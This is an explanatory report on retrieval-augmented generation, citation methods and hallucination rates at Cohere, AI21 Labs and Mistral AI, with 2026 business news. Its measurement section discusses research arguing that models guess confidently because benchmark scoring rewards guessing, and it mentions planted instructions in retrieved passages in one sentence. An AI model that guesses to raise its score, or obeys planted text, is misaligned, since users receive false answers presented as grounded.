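# Grounded generation and hallucination control as safety work at Cohere, AI21 Labs and Mistral AI

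## Three enterprise model companies and what they mean by safety

Cohere (Canada), AI21 Labs (Israel) and Mistral AI (France) develop language models and sell them, or services built on them, mainly to businesses and governments. All three are small next to OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers that lead the field. Much of what they offer under the heading of safety or trust concerns everyday use: answers that customers can trace to their own documents, fewer false statements, and confidential data that stays on machines the customer controls. Public debate about AI safety more often concerns the chance that very capable systems will do great damage. People disagree about whether work on the everyday problems counts towards the larger one.

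### The basic terms

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a huge amount of writing, adjusting billions of numerical settings until it assigns sensible probabilities to what comes next. Given "The capital of Canada is", a trained model assigns a high probability to "Ottawa" and a lower one to "Toronto". To write an answer, it picks a likely token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text and computes the probabilities again. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The model produces true sentences because true continuations are often likely, but nothing in this procedure checks them against the facts, so it also produces false ones.

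A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the supplied documents do not support. These two criteria can conflict, which causes a lot of confusion. Suppose a bank gives a model its 2024 travel policy, which caps hotel bills at €150 a night, but has since raised the cap to €180. An evaluator who checks answers against the document will pass €150, which is out of date, and fail €180, which is correct but not in the document. An evaluator who checks against the facts will do the reverse. A published hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which check the evaluator used.

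Grounded generation means producing an answer from documents supplied to the model, so that a reader can trace each claim to them. Systems usually supply the documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document store for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Many systems add a reranker, a model that reorders the search results by how well each answers the question. The answer may include inline citations, which link parts of the answer to the passages said to support them. The system generates these citations too, and they can be wrong.

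All of this is reliability work, the research and engineering that makes a model accurate, traceable and predictable in ordinary use. Alignment research is a separate but related field that aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are very capable. Much of the concern behind it is about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass harm through, for example, biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over AI systems.

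### Cohere

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019, and Gomez is its chief executive. Its products cover most of the steps in grounded generation. Embed turns text into numbers so that software can search by meaning, Rerank reorders search results by relevance, Compass searches a company's own files, and the Command models write the answers. North, the product Cohere now promotes most, is a platform for agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz*, an October 2026 report from the German news agency dpa in the Rhein-Zeitung, Cohere serves only businesses and governments, and its software can run in a private cloud, on the customer's own hardware or in a fully isolated network. Under this arrangement, called private deployment, the vendor cannot see what the customer does with the model.

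On 29 October 2026, Cohere announced the initial close of a funding round with a target of up to C$7 billion, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion (about €24 billion). The lead investor is Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl and Kaufland supermarkets, which also runs a cloud service on which it wants to offer Cohere's models. The Canadian government and the chipmaker Nvidia also took part. Digital-magazin's *Cohere* (2026) noted that the C$7 billion was only a target and that the announcement did not say how much money had been received. About two weeks later, BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026) described most of the sum as secured and put the workforce at more than 800.

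In its press release on the round, Cohere (2026) claimed that its customers had increased twentyfold in a year to 300, including the banks RBC and TD, Fujitsu and PwC. That would mean it had about 15 customers a year earlier, which is hard to believe of a firm founded in 2019, so the count presumably uses a narrow definition of a customer. Cohere also claimed 165 per cent growth in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of running contracts) but did not give the amount.

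The other large event of the year is Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg developer that builds specialised language models for governments and regulated industries. The two firms announced the plan in April 2026 with the backing of the German and Canadian governments, and Cohere said on 16 September that they had signed a definitive agreement, subject to final regulatory approvals. The combined company will trade as Cohere, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, a research centre in Heidelberg and more than 1,000 staff. Two Aleph Alpha executives will become its chief operating officer and chief research officer once the deal closes. Cohere calls the deal a "business combination", while dpa called it a de facto takeover by Cohere.

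The merger does not appear to have closed by the end of November. In mid-November BetaKit described it as "in the final stages of completion", and later that month a German news report citing *Der Spiegel*, *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere*, still referred to a signed agreement. It reported that the German finance ministry had approved a stake in Cohere that costs one euro and carries extensive special rights, and that the digital ministry wanted to discuss a much larger one. Canada had put in roughly €1 billion. Both governments will therefore part-own a company that is subject to the AI rules they write.

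### AI21 Labs

Amnon Shashua, Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen founded AI21 Labs in 2017. Shashua had earlier founded Mobileye, the driver-assistance company, and Shoham is an emeritus professor at Stanford. The company's first product was Wordtune, which proofreads and rewrites text. It then trained its own families of language models, Jurassic and later Jamba. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, AI21 aimed its models at corporate buyers. According to *AI21 Labs on track at last?*, a November 2026 Globes interview with Shoham and Goshen, the company reasoned that businesses held back from AI because they feared inaccurate answers and information leaks, and that a model designed to address both fears would reach customers that OpenAI and Anthropic could not.

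It was a reasonable bet, and Mistral, Cohere and dozens of others also made it. Chinese developers then began giving capable models away. In March 2025 AI21 changed course and launched Maestro, a system for managing several models and the agents that run on them. Its owners also looked for a buyer, but talks with several companies failed. The last talks were apparently with Nebius, a cloud provider. Globes reported on 18 May 2026 that AI21 would lay off 110 of its 180 employees and stop selling models as stand-alone products, because they were "not a sufficient source of income on their own". Nebius remained one of several customers with Maestro contracts, which AI21 valued at tens of millions of dollars in total.

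Shashua left soon afterwards. Orbach (2026), in *After Layoffs of More Than 60% of Employees*, a Hebrew article of 7 July, reported that he had told the company he would leave both it and its board, while Globes dates his departure to June. The two outlets also report different funding figures. Globes reports a $200 million round in 2023 at a valuation of $1.4 billion, whereas Orbach reports a $300 million round at the same valuation and a total of $636 million raised since the founding.

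By November AI21's remaining 70 or so people had switched again to what they call "lab-as-a-service", in which the company takes other developers' open models and trains them further on a customer's own information and procedures. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent just under a minute on AI21 at a conference in Berlin, citing a model it had helped Alice, an Israeli security firm, to train for internal use. Goshen told Globes, "Suddenly, we feel that we've found it." He may be right, but this is the company's fourth change of focus. The change makes AI21's safety claims harder to assess, because published tests of Jamba cover a model that the company no longer sells by itself, and the quality of the new service depends partly on models that AI21 did not make.

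### Mistral AI

Mistral is the youngest of the three. Arthur Mensch, from Google DeepMind, and Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample, from Meta, founded it in Paris in 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026; the figure is in Singapore dollars). The company became known for open-weight models. It publishes their weights, the numerical settings learned in training, so anyone can download the models, run them on their own machines and modify them.

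On 8 September 2026 Mistral announced a funding round of €3 billion at a valuation of about €21 billion, nearly double its €11.7 billion valuation a year earlier. Samsung, the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund and the investment firm PSG Equity led the round. CNA's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, a Reuters story, reported that Mistral had more than 125 customers and that its finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, expected annual recurring revenue of $1 billion by the end of the year. The same story put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion, about forty times Mistral's. Part of the new money will go into computing. Mistral is building a 44-megawatt data centre south of Paris and has committed €1.2 billion to another in Sweden.

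Mistral's showcase customers are manufacturers. In May 2026 Mensch announced a five-year agreement with Airbus, covering commercial aircraft, helicopters and defence, and a contract with BMW for models used in crash simulation and vehicle development. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that Mistral already supplies ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, with vision models that find etching defects in eight minutes. Reliability in this kind of work involves more than grounded generation, because inline citations would not help when a vision model misses a flaw in a silicon wafer.

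ASML also paid €1.3 billion in 2025 for 11 per cent of Mistral. Similarly, Cohere lists Bell Canada as a customer and Bell Ventures as a new investor. A buyer who is reassured by a vendor's reference customers should check how many of them own shares in it.

### Three things the word can mean

Within this industry, people use "safety" for at least three different goals, and an argument about one easily slides into an argument about another.

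The most modest goal is that the product works as promised. An assistant fails at this if it wrongly tells an insurance clerk that a policy covers flood damage. The clerk's employer and its client bear the loss, and the remedy is to make the product more reliable.

Security is a separate goal from accuracy. It means preventing leaks of customer records and intrusions into the system. Vendors use "sovereignty" for a wider version that also covers a supplier or foreign government cutting off access. Private deployment is a security measure, and a model deployed securely can still be inaccurate.

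Another goal is to keep AI from causing or enabling grave harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or cripple a power grid, or by acting beyond human control. Most of the victims would be people who had never bought or heard of the product. Alignment research and developers' published frameworks for assessing catastrophic risk address this goal, though some of the work toward it is not technical.

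These goals can conflict. A model that summarises a virology paper without error, cites the correct page and runs on an isolated server is reliable and secure, but in the wrong laboratory it would be dangerous, and its vendor would have no way of noticing. A similar conflict arose in the summer of 2026, when the American government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its most advanced models. Bergqvist, without naming Anthropic, concluded from such episodes that Europe needs its own supplier. For European buyers, a restriction defended as protection against grave harm had become a supply-chain security failure.

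Statements from the three companies show that Cohere and Mistral emphasize security, while AI21 emphasizes reliability. In ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose*, on the Aleph Alpha merger, Cohere's Gomez promised AI that is "powerful enough to compete, but secure and governable enough to trust". Security here mostly means control by the customer, and Cohere has spent accordingly. In November it completed its purchases of Aisle, which builds systems that find and repair software vulnerabilities, and Cubic, which reviews code. Explaining Maestro in March 2025, AI21's Shoham said that models would always be somewhat inaccurate and that the missing piece was a system that "adds oversight and increases reliability", by which he meant a product that works. Mistral's Bergqvist told Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet* that corporate clients want to be "careful and cautious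 about with whom and where they share" confidential data.

None of the three men used the word "safety" in these remarks, and all three were talking to the press about a product or a deal. The remarks are good evidence of what the companies think customers will pay for, but weak evidence of what their engineers do. Cohere, for example, has published a framework that deals with catastrophic risk. Mistral's leaders also talk about extremely capable AI. Lample, its chief scientist, said in May 2026 that general or even superhuman AI would probably appear very soon, and the disaster he went on to describe was Europe having no access to it.

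A buyer, regulator or researcher therefore has to judge whether making answers traceable and keeping data private makes these companies' AI safe, and in which of the three senses. The report first covers how a system produces a grounded answer with citations, how often answers go beyond their documents, and whether the citations support and explain the text they are attached to. It then covers private deployment, the new risks that documents carry into a model, the companies' record on misuse and catastrophic risk, and their reasons for spending as they do. All of this evidence is needed to judge whether reliability work should count as safety work.

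## How a grounded answer with citations is produced

In retrieval-augmented generation, software cuts files into passages, searches them and writes an answer. It may also rerank the search results, check the draft or decline to answer. Developers make choices at every step, and a bad early choice often shows up much later as a wrong answer that looks well supported.

The bank with the changing travel policy is a convenient example. An employee asks its assistant, "What is the hotel cap for 2026, and how soon must I claim?" Three passages in the bank's files matter:

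| Passage ID | Text |
|---|---|
| policy-2024 | Travel policy 2024. The hotel cap is €150 a night. |
| policy-2026 | Travel policy 2026. The hotel cap is €180 a night. |
| claims | Staff must claim hotel bills within 30 days of the trip. |

A good system should reply, "The cap is €180 a night, and you must claim within 30 days." The bank is fictional, but the three companies document most of the methods applied to it below.

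### Splitting the documents

Search software usually compares a question with passages, called chunks, instead of whole files, because a handbook on forty subjects matches no single question well. Long chunks keep a rule together with its exceptions, but short ones make search more precise and citations more useful. A Cohere citation identifies a document that the developer supplied, so a reader sent to a forty-page handbook still has to find the relevant sentence.

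The most common problem is that a chunk loses its context. A handbook might have the year on its cover and the hotel cap on page nine, so a program that cuts the text every 300 words would produce a chunk that reads "The hotel cap is €150 a night" with no date. The employee can then get the wrong figure, with a correct citation, even if every later step works. Copying each document's title and year into all its chunks, as in the table, prevents this and takes almost no extra work.

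Tables in the source files cause a related problem. If the bank sets a different cap for each city, careless extraction from a PDF can leave "€180" with no city attached. Cohere's Parse model, released in August 2026, converts documents into structured text and preserves tables, lists and page boundaries, according to the company's *Release Notes*.

### Searching

An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same to the question, and the search software returns the chunks whose vectors lie closest. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

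cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The cosine similarity of the toy vectors q = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3) is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, where 1 means they point the same way. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

Embedding search can find a passage about "accommodation limits" for someone who asked about a "hotel cap", but it is weaker on exact details. The 2024 and 2026 passages differ by two digits, so their vectors will be almost identical and the outdated one may well rank first. Keyword search has the opposite strengths and would match "2026" but miss "accommodation". Many systems run both and combine the results.

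The wording of the search also matters, and it may differ from the user's. In a Cohere tutorial that builds an assistant for new employees, the model first writes its own search queries. For the bank, one query could cover the 2026 hotel cap and another the deadline for claims. If the model drops "2026" while rewriting the question, the search loses the only word that separates the current policy from the old one.

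Cohere used to offer managed connectors, which linked its models to a customer's data sources, but it deprecated them in September 2025. Developers who call the Command models directly now have to arrange the search themselves, so the accuracy of the answers depends partly on their work as well as Cohere's. When the search fails, the model may answer from a passage on a related but different topic, or it may wrongly claim that something doesn't exist, such as a bank's policy. Users tend to blame the language model for both errors.

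### Reranking

An embedding model processes the question and the passage separately, while a reranker processes them together, which Cohere told VentureBeat lets it capture subtler relations between the two. This is slower because the reranker must process every candidate again for each question. Developers therefore use a faster search to narrow the candidates and the reranker to rank those that remain. Vercel, a cloud company that resells access to Cohere's rerankers, describes a common pattern of retrieving 50 to 200 candidates and passing the best 5 to 20 to the language model.

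Cohere launched Rerank 4 in December 2025 and has since replaced it with Rerank 5 as its top reranking model. The new models are small, with roughly 2 billion parameters in the Pro version and 500 million in the Fast one. They score each passage's relevance from 0 to 1. Cohere says the scores are calibrated, which should mean that about 80 per cent of passages scoring 0.8 are relevant. It suggests setting a score threshold below which the system searches again or replies "I don't know".

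Rerank 5 also introduced Context Focus, an optional feature that finds the most relevant passages in each document and returns their character positions. The developer can then send the language model only those passages, which saves money. But this could undo the splitting described above. For example, Context Focus might return only characters 20 to 50 of policy-2024, "The hotel cap is €150 a night.", and omit the title, which contains the year. Cohere advises using Context Focus for targeted questions and warns that tables, forms and code split less cleanly than prose.

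A more important limitation for the bank is that Rerank 5 does not accept instructions that change how it judges relevance, so nobody can tell it to prefer the policy now in force. The bank can put the year in the query, which may not work, or remove expired policies from the store. Removing them is much more reliable, but someone has to keep doing it.

An unchanged threshold can also become wrong if the scoring model changes. On 1 August 2026 Pinecone, which runs a search database, began serving requests for Rerank 3.5 with Rerank 4 Fast, and warned customers that the two models return different scores. A developer who missed the notice and kept the old threshold might have discarded good passages or admitted poor ones without seeing an error message.

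### Placing the passages in the input

The simplest way to give a model the surviving passages is to paste them in front of the question. In early 2023, however, the standard approach was to change the model's architecture so that it could take in outside text, which made the model harder to deploy. *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Ram, Levine and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that puts retrieved text before the input without changing the model or training it further. The method is called In-Context RALM, short for retrieval-augmented language modelling. The whole team worked at AI21, including two of its founders, Shashua and Shoham.

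An ordinary language model assigns a text of n tokens the probability

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one token given those before it. In-Context RALM adds a retrieved passage R to what each token depends on:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(xᵢ | R(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

The retriever uses the text so far as its query, so the passage can change as the text changes subject. Searching before every token would be slow. *FlashBack* (2024), a later paper on making such systems faster, describes the two settings that control the amount of computation. The stride s is the number of tokens between searches, and the query length ℓ is the number of recent tokens the retriever uses as its query. With a stride of 4, a text of 1,000 tokens needs 250 searches instead of 1,000. A longer stride means fewer searches, but the passage may no longer fit the text. Each new passage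 goes at the front of the input, so the model must also reprocess everything after it.

Ram and colleagues reported large gains across model sizes and varied collections of text, even with general-purpose retrievers, and larger gains when they adapted the retrieval and ranking to the task. The gains were in language modelling, meaning the model gave higher probabilities to the words that actually came next in existing documents. This is good evidence that a model can use pasted text without special training, but weaker evidence about whether it answers questions truthfully. They also argued that retrieval offers a natural way to attribute text to sources. This is partly true, since the system can record which passages were in the input, but if there were three, that record doesn't show which one supports which claim.

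The method was attractive because it works on models that developers cannot modify, including those available only over the internet. Developers now routinely paste passages into the input, usually labelling each with an identifier and a title, and they have to decide how many to include. Command A+, which Cohere released in May 2026, accepts 128,000 tokens of input, half as many as Command A Reasoning before it. Twenty passages of 500 tokens each take up only 10,000, so space is seldom the problem. Irrelevant passages are a bigger problem, because each expired travel policy, for example, adds a wrong figure that the model might use. Passages can also contain instructions planted by an outsider, a risk covered in the discussion of private deployment.

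### Training a model to answer from documents

An unmodified model may ignore the pasted passages or mix them with what it learned in training, so Cohere trains its models for the task. *Command A* (2025), the company's technical report on the model of that name, describes training examples in which retrieval is one kind of tool use. Each example contains a user's request, a list of available tools such as a search engine, reasoning about which tools to use, the calls to those tools and their outputs, and an answer that cites the outputs. Cohere's specially trained annotators wrote or corrected some of the examples. Language models generated others, which other models then checked.

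Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to reproduce the example answers. In preference tuning it learns from comparisons between several answers to the same request, with at least three annotators voting on which is better. The loss function for this stage, the quantity that training tries to make small, is simple when there are two answers, y₁ and y₂:

( R(y₁) − β ln[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − R(y₂) + β ln[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)] )²

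R is the score of an answer, π(y) is the probability that the model in training assigns to it, π₀(y) is the probability under the reference model, and β sets how closely training holds the new model to the reference. The loss reaches zero when

[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] / [π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)] = exp( (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β ).

Suppose the answer that cites policy-2026 scores one point higher than the answer that cites policy-2024, and β is 0.5. Training then raises the odds of the better answer over the worse one by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The model learns to write the kind of answer annotators prefer, but the formula has no term for where the model got its figure.

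Cohere trained six specialist versions of the model, for retrieval, code, safety, mathematics, multilingual work, and long inputs, and then averaged their parameters. Staff chose the weights of the average largely by hand. The weights must add up to one, so giving more to the code specialist leaves less for the others, and Cohere found the resulting damage to other skills hard to predict. It tracked some 500 measurements to keep the skills in balance. A new version can therefore improve at one skill and get worse at answering from documents, so a customer who upgrades has reason to repeat its own tests.

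Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) claimed a 20 per cent improvement over Command A Reasoning in answering questions from companies' cloud file systems. Cohere ran the test internally, with language models as judges, and the announcement gave no separate figure for citations. Cohere gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 1 April 2025. This helps the bank a little, because the model cannot have memorised a cap that the bank set for 2026, so a correct €180 must come from the documents or from luck.

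### Attaching the citations

One method works with nearly any model. The system numbers the passages, asks the model to write a passage number after each claim, and then replaces the numbers with links. *Citations*, in the documentation of the database company MariaDB, describes such a procedure. The method is inexpensive, but the model may write a number that matches no passage, and a number at the end of a long sentence doesn't show how much of the sentence the passage supports.

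Cohere's models mark both the beginning and the end of the supported text. The Command R models of 2024 did this in four stages. The model listed the documents relevant to the question, listed those it would cite, wrote the answer, and then wrote the answer again with tags around the cited words. For the bank, the first list would hold all three passages and the second only policy-2026 and claims. The lists help locate faults. If policy-2026 is in the first list but not the second, the search found it and the model wrongly left it out. The drawback of this method is that the model has to write the answer twice.

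Users of Cohere's online service receive the citations in a tidier form, described in Cohere's *RAG Citations*. Each has a start position, an end position, the cited words and the sources. Positions count characters in the answer from zero, and the end position is the one just after the last cited character. For the bank's answer, "The cap is €180 a night, and you must claim within 30 days.", the citations would be:

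| Start | End | Cited words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 23 | €180 a night | policy-2026 |
| 44 | 58 | within 30 days | claims |

An application can use the positions to highlight "€180 a night" and show the policy when the reader clicks it. The words "The cap is" have no citation and don't need one.

When the answer is streamed, the developer can choose between two citation modes. In accurate mode, the default, the model adds citations after it finishes the answer, which takes slightly longer but aligns them more precisely with the text. In fast mode, it writes them as it goes, and Cohere acknowledges that these citations are slightly less precise in their relevance. In Cohere's sample question about where the tallest penguins live, accurate mode produces two citations and fast mode produces three, with the extra one attached to words that merely repeat the question. The sample code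 under the heading for accurate citations also sets the mode to fast, so a developer who copies it will get fast citations.

The name "accurate" can mislead, because it refers mainly to the position of the citation. A model that looks for sources after it has finished writing may cite a passage that agrees with a claim but played no part in producing it. This is called a post-rationalised citation. Cohere says a fast citation appears when the model "uses" a piece of outside text, but the timing of the citation doesn't prove that the text shaped the claim either. Researchers have tested this directly, and their results are discussed later.

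Cohere published the weights of Command A+ for anyone to download. Citations are optional in the downloadable version. Each cited phrase sits between two tags, and the second tag lists the tool calls and results that support the phrase. If the bank's assistant ran one search for the cap and another for the deadline, the tag after "€180 a night" would list the first search and the position of policy-2026 in its results. A single phrase can cite several results from several searches. In *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, the model card for the most compressed version, Cohere Labs tells users to install an extra Cohere library to read the output accurately. Without it, customers who run the model on their own servers may find raw tags in the answers.

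Mistral makes much the same claim for its own models. Mistral AI's *Citations & References* describes them as "deeply trained" to ground answers in documents and provide sources, and tells developers to supply the documents as the result of a tool call, much as Cohere does. The documentation does not support the contrast people sometimes draw between citations trained into Cohere's models and a citation feature added separately to Mistral's. Cohere has published more about the training, which makes its claim easier to examine but does little to help a buyer judge whose citations are better.

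Mistral AI's document libraries store files and web pages, which its software indexes and searches for the customer. After a search, Mistral AI returns a record of the search with its start and end times, then the answer as a list of text pieces and references to source documents. The bank's answer might come back as text about the cap, a reference to policy-2026, text about the deadline and a reference to claims. The order shows where each reference falls, but the references don't give start and end positions in the text, so the application has to assume that each one covers the whole piece before it.

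An auditor can use the search record to confirm that the system searched before it answered. Libraries made in Vibe, Mistral's assistant, also work with agents that developers build through Mistral's programming interface, so the bank could maintain one set of policies for both. Mistral AI's *Quickstart* says it takes about ten minutes to get a first answer from a short list of frequently asked questions. That is far too little time to find out what happens when the library holds two versions of a policy.

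### Checking the draft

Simple code can catch some errors by checking that every cited ID belongs to a passage in the input, that the text between the start and end positions matches the text the citation quotes, and that every number in a cited phrase appears in the cited passage. If the model wrote "€150 a night" and cited policy-2026, the last check would fail.

One of Cohere's own beginner's guides fails the position test. In a sample answer about health benefits, the citation gives the range 14 to 88 for a phrase that begins "gym memberships", but in the answer printed above it, that phrase starts at position 41. The numbers would fit an answer that opened "Yes, we offer", so Cohere probably pasted the answer and the citation from two different runs. An application that highlighted characters 14 to 88 of the printed answer would mark the wrong words.

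Checking whether a passage supports a claim is harder, and systems usually give this job to another language model. AI21 built its product Maestro around checking. The developer writes requirements along with the task, and the system checks the output against them. The bank might require an answer under 40 words, a figure in euros, and a citation to the policy for the year of travel. Code can count the words, but checking the year requires some understanding of the documents, and a model that does this can make the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer. Such a system also cannot enforce requirements the developer left out, and it takes more time and computing for each question.

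Maestro's future is less clear, because AI21 has since switched to lab-as-a-service. Customers who bought Maestro for its checks should ask AI21 which ones it will keep maintaining and whether the new service includes them.

### Answering or abstaining

If policy-2026 is removed from the bank's store and the employee asks the same question, the search returns the documents policy-2024 and claims. The correct reply answers only the half of the question that these documents cover: "The documents give no cap for 2026. You must claim within 30 days." Its one citation, from position 51 to 65, links "within 30 days" to claims. A more helpful assistant might add that the cap was €150 in 2024, as long as it states the year.

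The reranker's threshold will probably not produce this reply. Policy-2024 is about the hotel cap, so a good reranker should still score it well above any sensible cut-off, even though it is not sufficient to answer the question. A threshold works when the store contains nothing on the subject, but it is much less useful when the store contains something close, which is common in a company with years of old policies. The model itself has to detect that a figure for 2024 does not answer a question about 2026. If the splitting step lost the year, even a perfect model will answer "€150 a night".

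AI21 sold a product, Contextual Answers, that was designed to decline questions the supplied text did not answer. It launched in July 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2023) and was meant for customer service, finance, law and similar work. The developer sent a text and a question and received an answer with a true-or-false field recording whether the answer was in the text. This field is more useful than a polite apology because software can act on it, for instance by passing the question to a person. LangChain, a toolkit for building such applications, included the fixed reply "Answer not in context" in its connector for the product. Another version of Contextual Answers searched a library of stored documents and returned its sources. The example in AI21 Labs' *Contextual Answers (Document library)*, which is similar to the bank's, is a question to the personnel files about how many days an employee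 may work from home.

AI21 Labs' *Contextual Answers [Single Document]* claimed that the product "prevents" made-up answers, and illustrated this with a question about how COVID-19 affected the financial crisis of 2008, to which the product returned nothing. That case is easy because the question makes no sense. In another of the company's examples, the product was given a passage reporting that the American economy grew 7 per cent in 2021 despite the Delta and Omicron variants, and was asked whether the economy shrank after Omicron arrived. It answered no and set the field to true. But Omicron only appeared in late November 2021, so growth over the whole year is almost no evidence of what happened after it arrived. The product should have replied that the text does not settle the question. This is the same mistake as using a 2024 cap for a 2026 trip.

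A single true-or-false field is also awkward for questions like the bank employee's, where the documents answer only half. If the system returns false, the employee doesn't get the deadline, which the documents do contain. If it returns true, the software may treat an incomplete answer as complete. Splitting the question in two before the search avoids this but requires more calls to the model.

How readily a system should abstain depends on the consequences of an error. Suppose a wrong figure costs the bank €30, the difference between the two caps for one night, and an abstention costs €5 of somebody's time in the personnel office. Answering is then worthwhile when 30p < 5, where p is the chance of error, so when p is below one in six. Errors would be far more serious in a hospital or a court, so the system should abstain far more often there. It is hard to estimate p because a calibrated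 relevance score estimates whether a passage is on the subject, not whether the answer is right. *Command A* describes tests on workplace policies in which some questions had no answer in the documents, and language models judged whether the system could tell which questions were answerable. A customer can build the same kind of test from its own files by deleting the passage that each question needs and counting how often the assistant answers anyway.

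## Measuring how often answers go beyond their documents

Better search, citation training and a willingness to abstain all reduce errors but don't eliminate them. The number that remains depends on the model, the documents and, to a surprising degree, how the tester counts errors.

### Why errors remain

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining, the first stage of training on a huge body of text, would produce errors even if every sentence in that text were true. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

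Their proof compares writing with a yes-or-no exam. Suppose an examiner mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of random false ones, and the task is to say which are valid. Any language model can serve as the examinee, because the examiner can count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. Kalai and colleagues show that a model with a poor exam result must also write false statements:

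error rate ≥ 2 × (exam error rate) − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of valid and false statements that the model could plausibly write. δ measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text that those statements make up. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, and E is usually far larger than V, so the result depends mostly on the exam error rate.

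A model cannot avoid some of these errors, such as getting birthdays wrong. No pattern connects a person's name with their birthday, so the model has to learn each one from its training text. Einstein's appears often enough to learn, but if a birthday is missing, the model can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Statisticians estimate the share of such unseen facts from the share that appear exactly once, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

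The fictional bank's hotel cap is the same sort of fact, since no public text contains it. The proof is a good argument for grounded generation when the facts are private.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and developers could in principle teach models to decline to answer during the training that follows pretraining. The team thinks models still guess because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that the team examined graded answers this way.

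They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and making the penalty fit. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t). A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right, the scores are:

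| Required confidence t | Points lost for an error | Expected score of the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 |

Kalai and colleagues list the penalty for a wrong answer at a confidence threshold of 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3. Under ordinary grading the guess gains 0.2 points on average, and with a penalty of 3 it loses 2.2. The bank's assistant should answer only when the chance of error is below one in six, so the matching penalty is 5.

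The arithmetic is sound, but the claim that test scoring explains why hallucinations persist is less certain. Developers advertise their scores on these tests, which gives them a reason to train models that guess, but Kalai and colleagues did not test whether changing the scoring reduces hallucinations. They point out that search does not remove the incentive, because a model that finds nothing useful still scores better by guessing.

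### When the search finds too little

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured what models do in that situation. It calls retrieved text sufficient if the text contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. The bank's 2024 policy is insufficient for a question about 2026, but a chunk that has lost its date and reads "The hotel cap is €150 a night" could well pass as sufficient, and the model would repeat the outdated figure.

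The team labelled 115 difficult questions by hand. Based on the percentages they reported, 63 came with sufficient text and 52 did not. Another language model then sorted each answer as correct, wrong or declined.

| Model | Wrong, text sufficient | Wrong, text insufficient | Declined, text insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
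| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most reliable model when the documents contained the answer, but it answered more than a third of the questions wrongly when they did not. The ranking is uncertain because each of the 52 questions is worth about two percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval around Gemini's 40.4 runs from roughly 27 to 54. The general pattern is better supported, since it also appeared in three larger sets of questions.

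Adding documents made the models less likely to decline. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from declining every question to declining 18.6 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 84.1 to 52 per cent. Some of this is welcome, because a model with documents should answer more questions. But Rashtchian and Juan, two members of the team, report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (2025) that Google's small Gemma model answered 10.2 per cent of questions wrongly when given no text and 66.1 per cent when given insufficient text. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, since questions for which search finds too little tend to be harder anyway. Even so, related passages seem to make a model more likely to answer when it should not.

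In the larger sets, the models also answered correctly without sufficient text between 35 and 62 per cent of the time. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and others came from what the models had learned in training. Joren and colleagues count them as successes, but a bank that wants every figure traced to a policy would not, because its employees would have no document to check.

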